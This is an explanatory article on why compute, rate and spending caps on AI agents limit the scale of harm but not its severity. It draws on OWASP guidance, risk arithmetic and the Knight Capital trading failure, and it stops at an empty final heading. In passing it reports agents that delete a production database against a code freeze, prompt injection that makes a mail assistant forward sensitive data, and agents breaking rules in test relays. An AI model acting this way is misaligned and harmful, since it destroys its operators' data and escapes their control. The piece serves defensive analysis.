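# Why compute quotas and spending caps limit the scale of AI harm but not its severity

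## What compute, rate and spending caps restrict

Operators of AI systems commonly cap the number of requests per minute, dollars spent per day, or copies running at once. A cap is any enforced upper limit on a resource an AI system uses or on the number of actions it takes, so it controls quantity. A cap of 1,000 emails a day stops the 1,001st email, regardless of what the emails contain. If the first email sends the company's payroll file to a stranger, the cap does not prevent that harm.

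This is obvious for email, but it is easier to forget when the cap is a number of tokens or a monthly budget, because those units are less directly connected to anything that could hurt a person.

Most of the systems that raise the problem are agents, which are AI systems that act over several steps through tools such as commands, emails or payments. A language model picks an action, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks the next action. Providers meter language model use in tokens, units of text of about three quarters of an English word each, so a 150-word email is roughly 200 tokens. Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained model, as opposed to training it.

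### The kinds of cap

| Cap | Unit | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Token cap | Tokens the model reads and writes, per request, task or day | The model's provider; the operator, in the software that calls the model |
| Training-compute cap | Arithmetic operations over a whole training run | The developer; the owner of the data centre; a government with the power to inspect either |
| Inference-compute cap | Chip-hours or operations that go into running the model | Whoever controls the chips |
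| Running-cost cap | Money that goes into running the model | The provider, through billing; the operator, in its own software |
| Rate limit | Requests or actions in a given time | The provider; the operator; the service at the receiving end, such as a mail server |
| Concurrency limit | Copies of the system running at once | The operator; the provider, per account |
| Time limit | Minutes or hours until a forced stop | Whoever controls the machine the agent runs on |
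| Step limit | Rounds of model call and tool use in one task | The operator, in the program that runs the agent |

Token caps and running-cost caps largely restrict the same thing in different units. Suppose a provider charges $10 per million tokens that the model writes. Ignoring the cost of what the model reads, a budget of $50 a day buys 5 million tokens, or 25,000 emails of 200 tokens each, at a fifth of a cent per email. The budget limits the number of emails, but the limit is high. To prevent even one email this way, an operator would have to set the budget at almost nothing, which would also stop the system from doing any useful work. An inference-compute cap sets the same kind of limit in chip-hours. It matters most to people who run models on their own hardware and have no provider's bill to cap.

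Unlike the other limits, a training-compute cap applies before the system exists. It can reduce severity indirectly, because a model trained with less compute tends to be less capable and may be unable to carry out some harmful tasks. But the cap no longer applies once the model is running, and even a small model can issue the command that deletes a database.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes security advice for software developers, gives detailed guidance on rate limits. Its page *Input threats*, which covers attacks made through the inputs to a running AI system, recommends a limit for each actor (a user, an access key or a session) and an overall limit across all actors, because attackers can spread their requests over many accounts. For agents, it also recommends limits on tool calls, outbound requests to other services and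 the steps of the program that coordinates the work. When a model's provider cannot practically impose a rate limit but the company deploying the model can, OWASP asks for a clear, documented handover of that responsibility.

In the OWASP page's example, an attack that needs 10,000 interactions takes about 167 hours at one a minute, roughly a week, during which somebody may notice. The overall limit matters too, since ten accounts at one a minute each would finish in under 17 hours. OWASP says that rate limiting slows attacks rather than preventing them outright, and it judges a limit by estimating how many interactions an attack needs and calculating the delay. For an attack that needs one interaction, the delay is zero. The example uses a large number because the attacks discussed on the page mostly rely on trial and error, such as hunting for an input that fools the model, or on bulk,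 such as copying the model from its harvested answers.

Some systems cannot operate under a tight rate limit. OWASP lists emergency dispatch and medical triage among the possible exceptions, and one wrong output in either could kill someone.

Concurrency limits cap how many copies of an agent run at once, and they multiply with the limits on each copy. Twenty copies that may each take 100 actions an hour can take 2,000 between them, so capping each copy doesn't cap the system's total unless the number of copies is also capped. Time and step limits are most useful against an agent stuck in a loop, which would otherwise repeat a failing action and run up charges until someone noticed. They also shorten the period in which an agent can stray. But a harmful action can come early in a task, and an agent allowed 50 steps can delete a folder on the second.

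Where a cap is enforced also determines what it can count. A model's provider can count tokens and requests, but it generally can't see whether an email the model drafted went to one person or to a mailing list of 50,000. That information is available at the mail server.

### Scale and severity

Scale is how many harmful acts occur, or how many separate targets they reach. Severity is how much damage one harmful act or incident does. Either can be high while the other is low.

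A shop's AI assistant that tells one customer the wrong closing time causes a small harm with a single act. If it tells 40,000 customers the wrong time, the scale is large but the severity is unchanged, at one wasted trip per person. An agent with access to a firm's servers can cause severe harm at the smallest scale, because one command could delete the only copy of the customer records and the firm may not survive. If an agent at a hosting company does the same to 300 client firms, one after another, the harm is large in both scale and severity.

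A cap of ten actions a day on all four cases would cut the 40,000 wrong answers and the 300 deletions to ten each, at least on the first day. The single wrong answer and the single deletion would go through unchanged. Ten firms would still lose their customer records, which is serious harm.

Total damage is the number of acts times the damage per act, so a cap on the number of acts limits the total only if something else limits the damage each act can do. Even limiting scale depends on counting the right thing, because one message to a mailing list of 50,000 people uses only one unit of an email quota.

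### Running-cost caps and payout limits

People use "spending cap" for two different controls. A running-cost cap, such as a daily budget for model calls, limits how much money is spent running the model. A payout limit restricts how much money an AI system may pay or commit to others.

A purchasing agent that orders parts for a factory might be able to draw on the company's bank account, while its operator caps spending on model calls at $20 a day. If a forged invoice fools the agent, it could transfer $400,000 to a fraudster. Reading the invoice and issuing the transfer would take a few thousand tokens, which cost cents at the price above, so the harm would use almost none of the day's budget.

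Suppose instead that the bank limits the agent's total payments to $1,000 a day. The same fraud can then cost the company at most $1,000 a day. Unlike a cap on running costs, a payout limit bounds severity because it restricts the money leaving the account, which is what the company stands to lose.

A $1,000 limit on what a factory's AI agent can spend restricts only direct financial loss. The agent can still email the factory's designs to a competitor, which costs nothing, or halt a production line by ordering $300 worth of the wrong valve. The limit also has to cover commitments, because an agent that can accept a supplier's terms by email may bind its owner to a contract worth far more than $1,000.

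A running-cost cap limits the bill for running the model just as directly. OWASP's guidance treats that bill and the damaging action as separate risks.

### OWASP on excessive agency

*LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* is an entry in the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranked list of security risks in software built on large language models (LLMs). It defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions in response to a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs, whatever made the model go wrong. The root causes it lists are excessive functionality (tools that can do more than the job needs), excessive permissions on other systems, and excessive autonomy (for example, deleting a user's documents without asking). Nearly all of its preventive measures address one of these causes, such as removing tools, narrowing what each tool does, cutting permissions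 and requiring a person to approve high-impact actions.

Rate limits appear separately from the preventive measures, alongside logging and monitoring, in a short list of options that "will not prevent Excessive Agency, but can limit the level of damage caused". The reasoning is that a rate limit reduces the number of undesirable actions in a given period, which improves the chance that monitoring discovers them before significant damage occurs.

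This is partly right, but it assumes that the significant damage comes late in a series of actions. In the entry's own example, whether that is true depends on what the attacker wants. An assistant that summarises a person's incoming mail uses an extension that can also send mail. An attacker emails instructions that the model follows (prompt injection), and the assistant searches the inbox for sensitive information and forwards it to the attacker. OWASP lists ways to prevent this: an extension that can only read mail, read-only access to the account, or a user who must press "send" on every draft. It adds that rate limiting on the sending interface could reduce the damage. A limit of five messages an hour will protect most of the mailbox from an attacker who wants all of it, forwarded message by message, provided the operator is alert. But an attacker who wants one password-reset link gets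 it in the first message, and monitoring can only detect the theft afterwards.

The current edition of the OWASP LLM Top 10, which OWASP (2026) published in early August, moves Excessive Agency from sixth place to third. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account of the changes, the ranking gives three quarters of the weight to a vote among practitioners and one quarter to 7,714 recorded incidents, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. The vote and the incident record agree most clearly on this entry. That is decent evidence that agents with too much access are a common source of trouble, but weaker evidence about severity, since a count of incidents doesn't measure the damage each one did.

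The sentence about rate limits comes from the 2025 text and should be cited that way. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security firm's comparison of the two editions, reports that the mitigations for excessive agency "did not change much from 2025". It lists fewer tools, narrower functions and permissions, tools that run with the user's own rights, no open-ended tools, and human approval for high-impact actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* gives a similar but shorter list. Neither mentions rate limits for this risk. This emphasis fits OWASP's announcement (2026), in which Steve Wilson, the list's founder, calls for enforceable controls on what AI systems "can access, decide and do".

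### OWASP on unbounded consumption

Caps are a main remedy for a different entry on the list, Unbounded Consumption. Infosecurity Magazine describes this as the risk that an application allows excessive and uncontrolled runs of the model, letting attackers disrupt the service, inflict unsustainable costs or steal the model by cloning it. The advice includes quotas on the number of requests one source can make in a given period. A cap limits these harms directly because they either consist of heavy consumption or depend on it.

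Limiting the number of requests is not enough to control spending, because some requests cost far more than others. A request can be much more expensive if the model reasons at length before answering, or if an agent turns it into many further operations. Invicti reports that the 2026 edition now describes the risk as a cost asymmetry, in which an attacker who spends almost nothing can trigger very expensive computation. The edition therefore calls for cost controls that account for tokens, spending caps, and circuit breakers, which Citadelo explains as automatic limits on loops and on recursion depth (how many layers deep an agent's calls can nest).

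A cap on the number of requests doesn't limit how much each one costs, just as a cap on the number of emails doesn't limit how much damage each one does. Software can track a request's cost as it rises and cut the request off, but no comparable meter exists for the damage in an email.

Renumbering also makes the two entries easy to confuse. LLM06 meant Excessive Agency in the 2025 edition, but in the 2026 edition it means Unbounded Consumption, which rose from tenth place to sixth. If a supplier answers a security questionnaire with "LLM06: mitigated by spending caps", the answer is reasonable only under the 2026 numbering.

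## How to calculate what a cap does to the risk of serious harm

Insurers estimate a year's claims from two quantities: how many losses occur and how large each one is. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022), an empirical study of what cyber incidents cost, uses the terms frequency analysis for the occurrence of events and severity analysis for their size. The same split works for an AI agent. Suppose it takes N actions in a year, and action number i causes a loss of Xᵢ dollars, which is zero for nearly every action. The total harm S is then

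S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

If an AI can take at most N actions, and each can cause at most M dollars of harm, the total harm cannot exceed N × M dollars. A cap sets N but does not affect M. If the harm from a single action has no limit, the total has no limit either, even when N is 1.

An agent limited to 100 payments a day, each of up to $200, can lose at most $20,000 a day.

N × M describes the worst case, which may be very unlikely. An operator also needs probabilities to find out what a cap does to the likely outcome.

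### The $2 million database

An invented example shows the arithmetic. An agent looks after a firm's servers and takes 1,000 actions a day. Each action has a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying a database that would cost $2 million to replace. (The numbers are made up, but the event is realistic: *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on spending limits for agents, recounts how an agent deleted a production database in July 2025 during an explicit code freeze.)

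If each action independently has a chance p of destroying the database, the chance that N actions all leave it intact is (1 − p)^N, and the chance of losing it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 1 in 100,000, an agent taking 1,000 actions a day, or 365,000 a year, has about a 97% chance of destroying the database within a year. A cap of 100 actions a day lowers that to about 31%.

| Cap (actions per day) | Expected losses per year | Chance of at least one loss in a year | Cost of each loss |
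|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.65 | 97% | $2 million |
| 100 | 0.365 | 31% | $2 million |
| 10 | 0.0365 | 3.6% | $2 million |
| 1 | 0.00365 | 0.36% | $2 million |

(The expected losses assume that the firm rebuilds the database each time, so that the agent can destroy it again.)

Cutting the cap from 1,000 actions a day to 100 lowers the chance of a loss only about threefold. At 1,000 actions a day the firm should expect three or four losses a year, so it can avoid most of them and still suffer one. Below 100 actions a day, the chance falls almost in proportion to the cap. Getting it down to 1% a year would require a cap of fewer than three actions a day, which is little enough work to do by hand.

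The last column doesn't change. A firm that can't survive a $2 million loss is less likely to fail under the cap, but it still fails if the loss happens.

The table's figures also hold only if the work the cap prevents is never done. If the firm needs all 365,000 actions, a cap of 100 a day spreads them over ten years, and the chance of losing the database at some point in those ten years is again 97%. The cap then delays the risk without reducing it, though the delay is useful if the firm spends it fixing the agent. The cap also reduces the risk permanently if the firm finds that nine tenths of the actions were unnecessary.

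The cap of 100 cuts the expected loss from $7.3 million a year to $730,000. A tested backup that lowered M, the cost of each incident, to $20,000 would instead cut it to $73,000, with the agent still working at full speed.

### When losses vary in size

When losses vary in size, a cap makes the largest loss in a typical year smaller. Every loss in the database example is the same size, so the cap doesn't affect severity there. But many losses fall anywhere from a few dollars to many millions, and an agent that makes fewer mistakes has fewer chances of making an exceptionally bad one.

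How much smaller depends on how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. The Pareto distribution is a common model for losses with a heavy tail, where huge losses are rare but not negligible. For losses above some threshold u, it sets the chance that a loss exceeds x at (u/x)^α, where α is the tail exponent. A smaller α means a heavier tail.

Among n such losses, the expected number above x is n(u/x)^α. The largest loss will usually be near the x where this number equals one, which is x = u × n^(1/α). Cutting n by a factor of ten cuts the typical largest loss by a factor of 10^(1/α), or about 4.6 with α = 1.5. With that α, if each mistake costs at least $1,000, the worst mistake in a year with 1,000 of them typically costs around $100,000, and the worst in a year with 100 costs around $22,000.

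This is a real benefit, so caps do have some effect on severity, but it concerns the typical year. In this example, the chance that any given mistake costs more than $10 million is one in a million with or without the cap. The cap lowers the yearly chance of such a loss from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000, but the average size of such a loss is $30 million either way. As with the database, ten capped years carry the same risk as one uncapped year.

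### How heavy the tail of cyber losses is

Nobody has a long record of losses caused by AI agents, so the nearest evidence comes from cyber incidents at companies. In much of that evidence, the estimated tail exponent is below 1, which means a heavier tail than in the example above.

The most recent estimate comes from Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*. They used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 incidents that hit at least two organisations. Insured losses are a poor guide to economic losses, because policies have deductibles and limits, so they measured each incident by its number of victims, weighted by year. Their fit implies a tail exponent of 0.74, which makes an incident ten times larger only about 5.5 times rarer. (The exponent they print is 1.74, because it describes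 the probability density. The exponent for the chance of exceeding a given size is lower by one.)

That estimate is unreliable for the largest incidents. Henderson and colleagues calculate that an incident 100 times larger than the biggest in their data should occur about every 206 years, but the standard deviation across their resampled fits is 621 years. Two distributions with thinner tails, one of them the lognormal, fitted slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. The number of victims is also only a proxy for dollars.

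Studies that use other data mostly agree on a very heavy tail. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024), a review, cites exponents of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses and 0.7 to 1.2 for operational losses at banks, where six of eight business lines were below 1, though only two significantly so. *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) analysed three large databases and concluded that cyber losses have an infinite mean "in most cases". By contrast, *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) examined cyber complaints, most of them about fraud, and its estimates work out at 1.17 to 1.24.

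The average loss depends heavily on whether the exponent α is just above or just below 1. When α is greater than 1, the mean loss is αu/(α − 1), which is three times the threshold u at α = 1.5, about five times at 1.24 and about seven times at 1.17. When α is 1 or below, the mean is infinite. In practice, the average of past losses never settles, because sooner or later a new loss will be large enough to pull it up. If an operator then multiplies the number of mistakes a cap allows by the average past loss, the result depends mostly on which disasters happen not to have occurred yet.

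A firm with finite assets can't literally have an infinite mean loss. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) acknowledges that nobody can be sure a real dataset comes from such a model, and that modellers can avoid the problem by cutting off losses at some level. But the average loss then depends on the cutoff. With an exponent of 0.74, raising a high cutoff tenfold nearly doubles the average. This cutoff is the same M as before, and the operator has to find something in the real world that enforces it.

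A heavier tail can also make a cap look more effective than it is. If a cap cuts the number of losses to a tenth, the typical largest loss falls by a factor of about 22 at a tail exponent of 0.74, compared with 4.6 at an exponent of 1.5. With the heavier tail, someone who compared two or three capped years with two or three uncapped ones would probably see a dramatic improvement, even though the chance of a loss above some fixed, ruinous amount had fallen only about tenfold.

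### When the worst action comes first

These calculations all treat actions as independent draws, like repeated rolls of a die. Research on language models often does the same. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the probability that at least one of n user queries will carry a risk of harmful output above a chosen threshold. As in the database formula, this probability is one minus the product of each query's chance of staying below the threshold. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) predicts how such risks grow with the number of queries, but notes that its forecasts don't cover changes in the kind of queries and that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model.

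An agent pursuing the wrong goal, or an attacker's goal, may take its most damaging action first, because it doesn't pick its actions at random.

Suppose that on one day in 100 an attacker slips instructions to the server agent, and its first action that day is to destroy the database. All its other actions are harmless. Over a long period the firm's logs will contain one destructive action per 100,000, as in the original example. If the firm imposes its cap of 100 actions a day, the agent still gets its first action every day, so the chance of a loss is still 1 in 100 per day and 97% per year. The chance would be the same with a cap of one action a day.

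The firm can't tell from the average failure rate alone which of these situations it is in. It would have to check when the harmful actions occur. If they cluster at the start of a task or follow a particular kind of input, a cap on quantity will reduce the risk much less than the formula predicts. Another warning sign is a rise in the failure rate per action after the cap is introduced. In the example, it would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000.

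Some experimental evidence suggests that agent failures are not independent. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran two copies of an agent in relay on an isolated test computer. The first worked on a task for up to seven steps, then the second took over its files for up to eight more. Both copies broke the rules in four times as many relays as their separate failure rates would imply if the failures were independent. This is evidence of a common cause, such as a task that makes rule-breaking more likely. Operators can't infer from it how often a misdirected agent starts with its worst action, which depends on who is directing the agent and what they want.

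### Harm before somebody stops the agent

OWASP's argument for rate limits, that they give monitoring time to work, can be turned into a calculation. The harm done before a stop is roughly

rate of harmful actions × delay before the stop × loss per action

Suppose an agent starts deleting customer files, one per action, and is stopped after a delay of three days. The firm loses 3,000 files if the agent deletes 1,000 a day, and 300 if it deletes 100 a day. Halving the delay reduces the loss as much as halving the rate.

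In one of the databases that Eling and colleagues studied, the median time between a cyber incident and its first notice was 33 days, and some very long delays raised the mean to 182. An agent that deletes 100 files a day would delete 3,300 in 33 days and 18,200 in 182. A firm that reads its agent's logs every morning should notice failures much sooner, but it should plan for those that the logs don't make obvious.

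The formula doesn't cover the first action. Even if an alarm goes off the instant a harmful action finishes, that action has already happened, which means losing one customer file or, for the database, the whole $2 million. Stopping the first action requires a check before it runs, which limits what an action may do, regardless of the rate.

### Low-stakes settings

In *Low stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes when this kind of after-the-fact correction works. He calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions" and care instead about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. If the system starts to misbehave, people can then correct it before anything irreversibly bad happens.

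Christiano introduced the definition to isolate the research problem of finding a good objective to train AI systems on. He wasn't writing about caps, but his formal version contains the same two quantities. He writes ρ for the largest difference one decision can make, and k for the latency, the number of decisions the system makes before training can take account of an earlier one. The total damage possible before retraining is ρk, and his guarantee means something only when ρk is small compared with everything at stake.

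A rate limit lowers k, since the agent makes fewer decisions in the same number of days, but it doesn't change ρ. If the firm with the server agent can retrain or replace it once a week, then k is 7,000 without a cap and 700 with the cap of 100 a day. With ρ at $2 million, the cap reduces the worst case for the week from $14 billion to $1.4 billion, which is still a serious loss. Even with k at 1, the firm has $2 million at risk. For a purchasing agent whose payments can never cost the firm more than $200 each, the same cap gives a worst case of $140,000 for the week. A larger company could absorb that loss and correct the agent afterwards.

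So caps can be enough in a low-stakes setting. Before relying on one, an operator should ask whether any single permitted action, or a handful of them, could do damage the organisation would seriously regret. If so, the setting isn't low-stakes, however tight the cap.

Christiano adds that a situation can be very risky even if every individual decision is low-stakes, because it can get worse in thousands of tiny pieces that people don't understand. When we multiply rate by delay, the delay then has no end, because nobody realises there is anything to stop. A cap slows this kind of decline, but somebody still has to be able to recognise it.

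### What logs can tell an operator about a cap

Operators already running an agent can estimate a cap's effect from its records rather than guess probabilities. Zhao and colleagues studied how well this works for gates, which are rules that stop an agent or block an action when a monitoring model gives that action a high risk score. They replayed recorded tasks up to the point where a new gate would have acted. The same method should apply to step limits, which also end a task at a known point.

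The method depends on the log recording when harm happened. In one set of 300 tasks, logs with the timing of each harm supported the claim that a gate would keep the share of harmful tasks to at most 6.4%. Without the timing, the lowest limit they could support was 15.9%, because some of the harm might have come before the stop. For an operator considering a limit of 50 steps, a log that records only that a task ended badly is not much use, because the damage may have occurred at step 2.

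Logs are much less useful for predicting the effect of a rule that refuses an action and lets the agent carry on, such as a rate limit that returns an error message. The agent may respond by trying something that no earlier log contains. For one such rule, the existing logs could only narrow the share of harmful tasks to between 10% and 45%. Zhao and colleagues then saved the state of the test computer before each refusal and reran only what came afterwards. This gave an estimate of 15.8%, compared with a live result of 16.5%. They also found that the rule stopped more tasks than the replay predicted when the prompt mentioned it, so agents that are told about their quota may behave differently from those in the logs.

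### Why test results need a limit on attempts

A cap can be necessary even where it isn't sufficient. A safety test covers a certain number of attempts, and an agent in use may make far more. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, worked out how many attempts a perfect test record can vouch for. (*AGENT-RISK* has an "execution budget" too, but there it means the number of reruns an evaluator needs, not a limit on the agent.)

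The paper starts from a common way of testing for dangerous abilities. Evaluators split a long task into milestones, start the agent at each one in turn, and count how often it reaches the next. In the published test that the paper reanalyses, two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten unaided runs at each of four milestones.

Suppose a developer wants to claim, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of ever completing the whole task. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the clean record supports that claim for up to 169 attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. A more exact computer-assisted proof raises that number to 185. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same record supports the claim for only 10 attempts. A developer who relies on the record therefore has to enforce the corresponding limit on attempts.

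The difference between 169 and 10 comes from whether failures erase progress. Let q be the chance of passing any one milestone and B the number of attempts. While the overall risk is small, it is about B × q⁴ if failures erase progress and about (B × q)⁴/24 if they don't. Cutting the attempts tenfold therefore reduces the risk tenfold in the first case and 10,000-fold in the second. This means a cap can reduce risk much more for a long task with saved progress than it did for the database.

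The database can be lost in one step, so it gets no such help. The firm would need about 13 million test actions without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that the chance of a loss over a capped year is below 1%. Without the cap, it would need about 135 million, roughly ten times as many, but even 13 million is out of reach for most firms.

Even a risk estimate based on a test with no successes and an enforced limit on attempts assumes that the agent's chance of success at each step in real use is never higher than it was in the test, whatever has happened before. The test doesn't check this assumption. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues list ways it can fail: the prepared starting points may differ from the situations the agent reaches by itself, several attempts may share a hidden cause, or the agent may improve as it goes. An attacker who gives the agent a working password between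 the test and the real task would also break the assumption, and the agent might then need only one attempt.

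## Harms that come from repetition, and how to make a cap stop them

Caps are the right tool against harms in which each act does little damage and the total grows with the number of acts. To check whether a harm is of this kind, an operator can divide the largest total loss they could accept by the most one act can cost. If a shop could absorb a loss of $1,000 and its AI assistant gives refunds of at most $5, the result is 200, so a cap of 200 refunds keeps the loss within that limit. For the $2 million database, a firm that could absorb a loss of $100,000 gets one twentieth, so even one action is too many.

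The result also has to be larger than the number of acts the system needs for its normal work. A shop that issues 500 honest refunds a day can't cap them at 200. It has to lower the $5 or count something narrower, such as refunds to customers who never returned anything.

### Runaway bills

An agent stuck in a loop might make a 30-cent call every two seconds, which adds up to $9 a minute, or almost $13,000 a day.

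Developers have seen bills climb at about this speed. One reported that charges for the Gemini API, the paid service through which software calls Google's models, grew by $200 in 20 minutes even after they had deleted all their access keys, according to PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs*. The billing data may have lagged behind the use. At that rate, a hobbyist would have had about 50 minutes to notice before losing $500. A cap that tracks the running cost and blocks the next call once the limit is reached would help here.

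### Bulk phishing and spam

Phishing messages trick people into handing over passwords or money. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of deception among the attacks that agents can accelerate. At the price used earlier, one such email costs a fifth of a cent to write.

Suppose, for illustration, that one recipient in 2,000 falls for the email and loses $1,000. Each email then does an average of 50 cents of harm, 250 times what it costs to write. A daily budget of $50 would cover 25,000 emails, which would mean about 12 victims and $12,500 in losses every day. To keep the expected number of victims to one a month, the cap would have to be about 67 emails a day. Writing that many costs only 13 cents, so the cap has to count recipients instead of dollars.

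A cap on messages can be quite tight if it counts only the right ones. A customer-service agent mostly answers people who wrote first, so its operator could leave those replies uncapped and allow only 20 messages a day to strangers. That would ruin a phishing campaign without hindering the agent's normal work. The operator's cap doesn't restrain a criminal who runs a model on their own computer. The limits that matter then are those of the mail services that carry and receive the messages. A cap also wouldn't stop a single well-aimed fraudulent email to an accounts department, because that harm doesn't depend on repetition.

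### Copying a model by mass querying

Someone who collects enough of a model's answers can train a cheaper model to imitate it. A single answer is almost useless for this. If the copier needs a million answers of 500 tokens each, they cost $5,000 at $10 per million tokens. That is little compared with the cost of developing a strong model, so the price alone won't deter anyone.

A limit of 1,000 answers a day would stretch the job to 1,000 days, but someone with 100 accounts could finish in ten. Providers therefore need to restrict the number of accounts. Low caps for new customers help. Google moves Gemini API customers to higher tiers as their total spending and the age of their account increase. Tech Dev Notes (2026), which reproduces Google's billing page as of June, gives a cap of $250 for the first paid tier. The second tier has a cap of $2,000 and requires $100 in payments and three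 days since the first payment. The third has a cap of $20,000 to more than $100,000 and requires $1,000 in payments and 30 days. In the example, $250 buys 50,000 answers, so the copier would need 20 new accounts, or would have to pay and wait to reach a higher tier.

The patient copier is the hard case. A large, honest company may well request a million answers, and volume alone doesn't distinguish the two.

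OWASP applies the same reasoning to other attacks that rely on mass querying. It estimates that an attacker who knows nothing about a model needs thousands of queries to fool it, or to reconstruct information about its training data from its answers. But it adds that limits on access and volume lose their value when the attacker can practise on the same model or a similar one elsewhere. The failed attempts then happen on the attacker's own machine, and the capped system receives only the attempt that works.

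### Very long chatbot conversations

Most single replies from a chatbot do no harm. Parents and regulators worry about harms that build up over many hours, such as lost sleep, dependence, or a false belief that the chatbot keeps agreeing with. A reply costs a fraction of a cent, so a cap on running costs that is large enough for ordinary use also allows a great deal of unhealthy use. The amount of use at which the harm becomes serious is hard to name because it depends so much on the person.

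A token cap on each conversation has some effect on long conversations, because a chatbot normally processes the whole conversation again before every reply, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the total tokens processed. But the user can open a new conversation. To be effective, a cap has to count a person's time across all their conversations, and if it applies only to children, the company also has to know which users are children.

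In late 2025, Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, introduced a daily time limit on open-ended chats for under-18s as a step towards ending those chats for them. It cited questions from regulators and others about how these chats affect teenagers even when content filters work. Filters judge single messages, so this concern is about the total amount of chat, which a time limit restricts. Because the limit was a short transition to a ban, it is poor evidence of what a permanent limit would achieve. A daily limit also wouldn't prevent the harm from a single reply that encourages a suicidal user, since that reply can come in the first minute.

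### Knight Capital

A trading failure in 2012 shows how fast small acts can add up when a limit can't stop them. Knight Capital, a large American broker, used conventional software (not AI) to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator.

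On 1 August 2012, while processing 212 small customer orders, the software sent millions of orders in 45 minutes, resulting in more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of other shares, and it lost over $460 million on these positions. The average trade was for about 100 shares and lost about $115.

The software had once contained a cap against this. A counter added up the shares already traded and stopped the program when it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using that part of the program in 2003, moved the counter elsewhere in 2005, and never retested the old part. In July 2012 a technician forgot to copy new code to one of eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August, customer orders triggered the old code on that server, which kept trading after the orders were filled because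 it no longer had the counter to stop it.

Knight had a second limit, a maximum position of $2 million in the account where the unwanted trades piled up, but it hadn't connected this limit to anything that could block orders. Its main monitoring tool fell behind when trading was heavy, raised no alerts, and didn't display the limits, so staff had to remember them. Before the market opened, Knight's systems also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault. The SEC notes that Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

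Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. If they grew steadily, an automatic stop at $2 million would have acted within the first second. If Knight had then lost the same share of that smaller position (about 7%), it would have lost around $140,000. This is a rough estimate, since orders already on their way would still have gone through. On the same assumptions, a stop after a full minute would have kept the loss to roughly $10 million.

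A cap on the number of orders would have been a worse choice than a cumulative limit on exposure, the total value of the positions at risk. Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, so an order cap would have had to be enormous. An exposure limit can be much tighter because it applies directly to what the firm stands to lose.

### Reserving the cost before the call

Knight's software traded first and checked afterwards, and many budgets for AI systems work the same way. Suppose 20 copies of an agent share a budget of $50 a day and have spent $49. If the software adds up costs only when calls finish, all 20 copies can see $1 left and each start a call that costs $5, bringing the day's bill to $149.

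To prevent this, the software has to set the money aside first. Before each call, it works out the most the call could cost, which is the number of tokens going in at the input price plus the maximum number the model may write at the output price. With an input price of $2 per million tokens and an output price of $10, a call that reads 50,000 tokens and may write up to 20,000 can cost at most 30 cents. The software lets the call start only if

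money spent + money reserved for calls in progress + worst case for this call ≤ cap

When the call ends, the software records the actual cost and releases the rest of the reservation. The check and the reservation must be one indivisible operation. Otherwise, two copies can both pass the check before either has reserved anything. The worst case must also include any paid tools the call can use, such as web search.

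Reserving the most each call could use means refusing some calls that would have fit under the cap, because most calls use less than that. An operator who finds this too restrictive can lower the maximum reply length, which shrinks every reservation.

### Retries and sub-agents

The same budget has to cover every call a task causes, including those the operator didn't ask for directly. Software often repeats a failed call automatically, and the failed call may still cost money. Agents can also start further copies, called sub-agents, to handle parts of the task. If an agent has a budget of $10 and gives ten sub-agents $10 each, and each of those does the same for ten more, the task can cost $1,110. Sub-agents should therefore draw on the first agent's $10.

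*Bounded Loops* proves how large the total can get in one common arrangement. A task consists of several steps, each with a maximum number of attempts. After every attempt, a separate check that the agent can't edit decides whether the step is finished. If a later step fails for good, it may send an earlier step back to be redone, and this repair gives the affected steps a fresh set of attempts. The total number of attempts can't exceed

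(R + 1) × (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₖ)

where mᵢ is the number of attempts allowed at step i and R is the maximum number of repair rounds in the whole run. Five steps with ten attempts each and two repair rounds give at most 150 attempts, and the operator can calculate this before the run starts.

The proof depends on R being one total for the whole run. If each step had its own repair allowance, according to the paper, two steps could keep sending each other back for ever, because each repair would restore the allowance the last one used up. The count also has to survive a crash, so the software reads it from a permanent log. When the developers kept it in memory, restarts reset it and the test run never ended.

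The formula limits the number of attempts, not how much they cost. If the operator also enforces a limit of $2 per attempt, the 150 attempts can cost at most $300.

The software described in *Bounded Loops* also stops a run early if several attempts in a row change nothing. In tests with this limit set to three attempts and an overall maximum of ten, the rule ended stalled runs three to seven attempts sooner. The tests used a scripted worker, so they confirm the arithmetic but don't show how real agents behave. The rule is easy to add, though, and is aimed at the stuck agents that cause runaway bills.

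### Which limits actually stop spending

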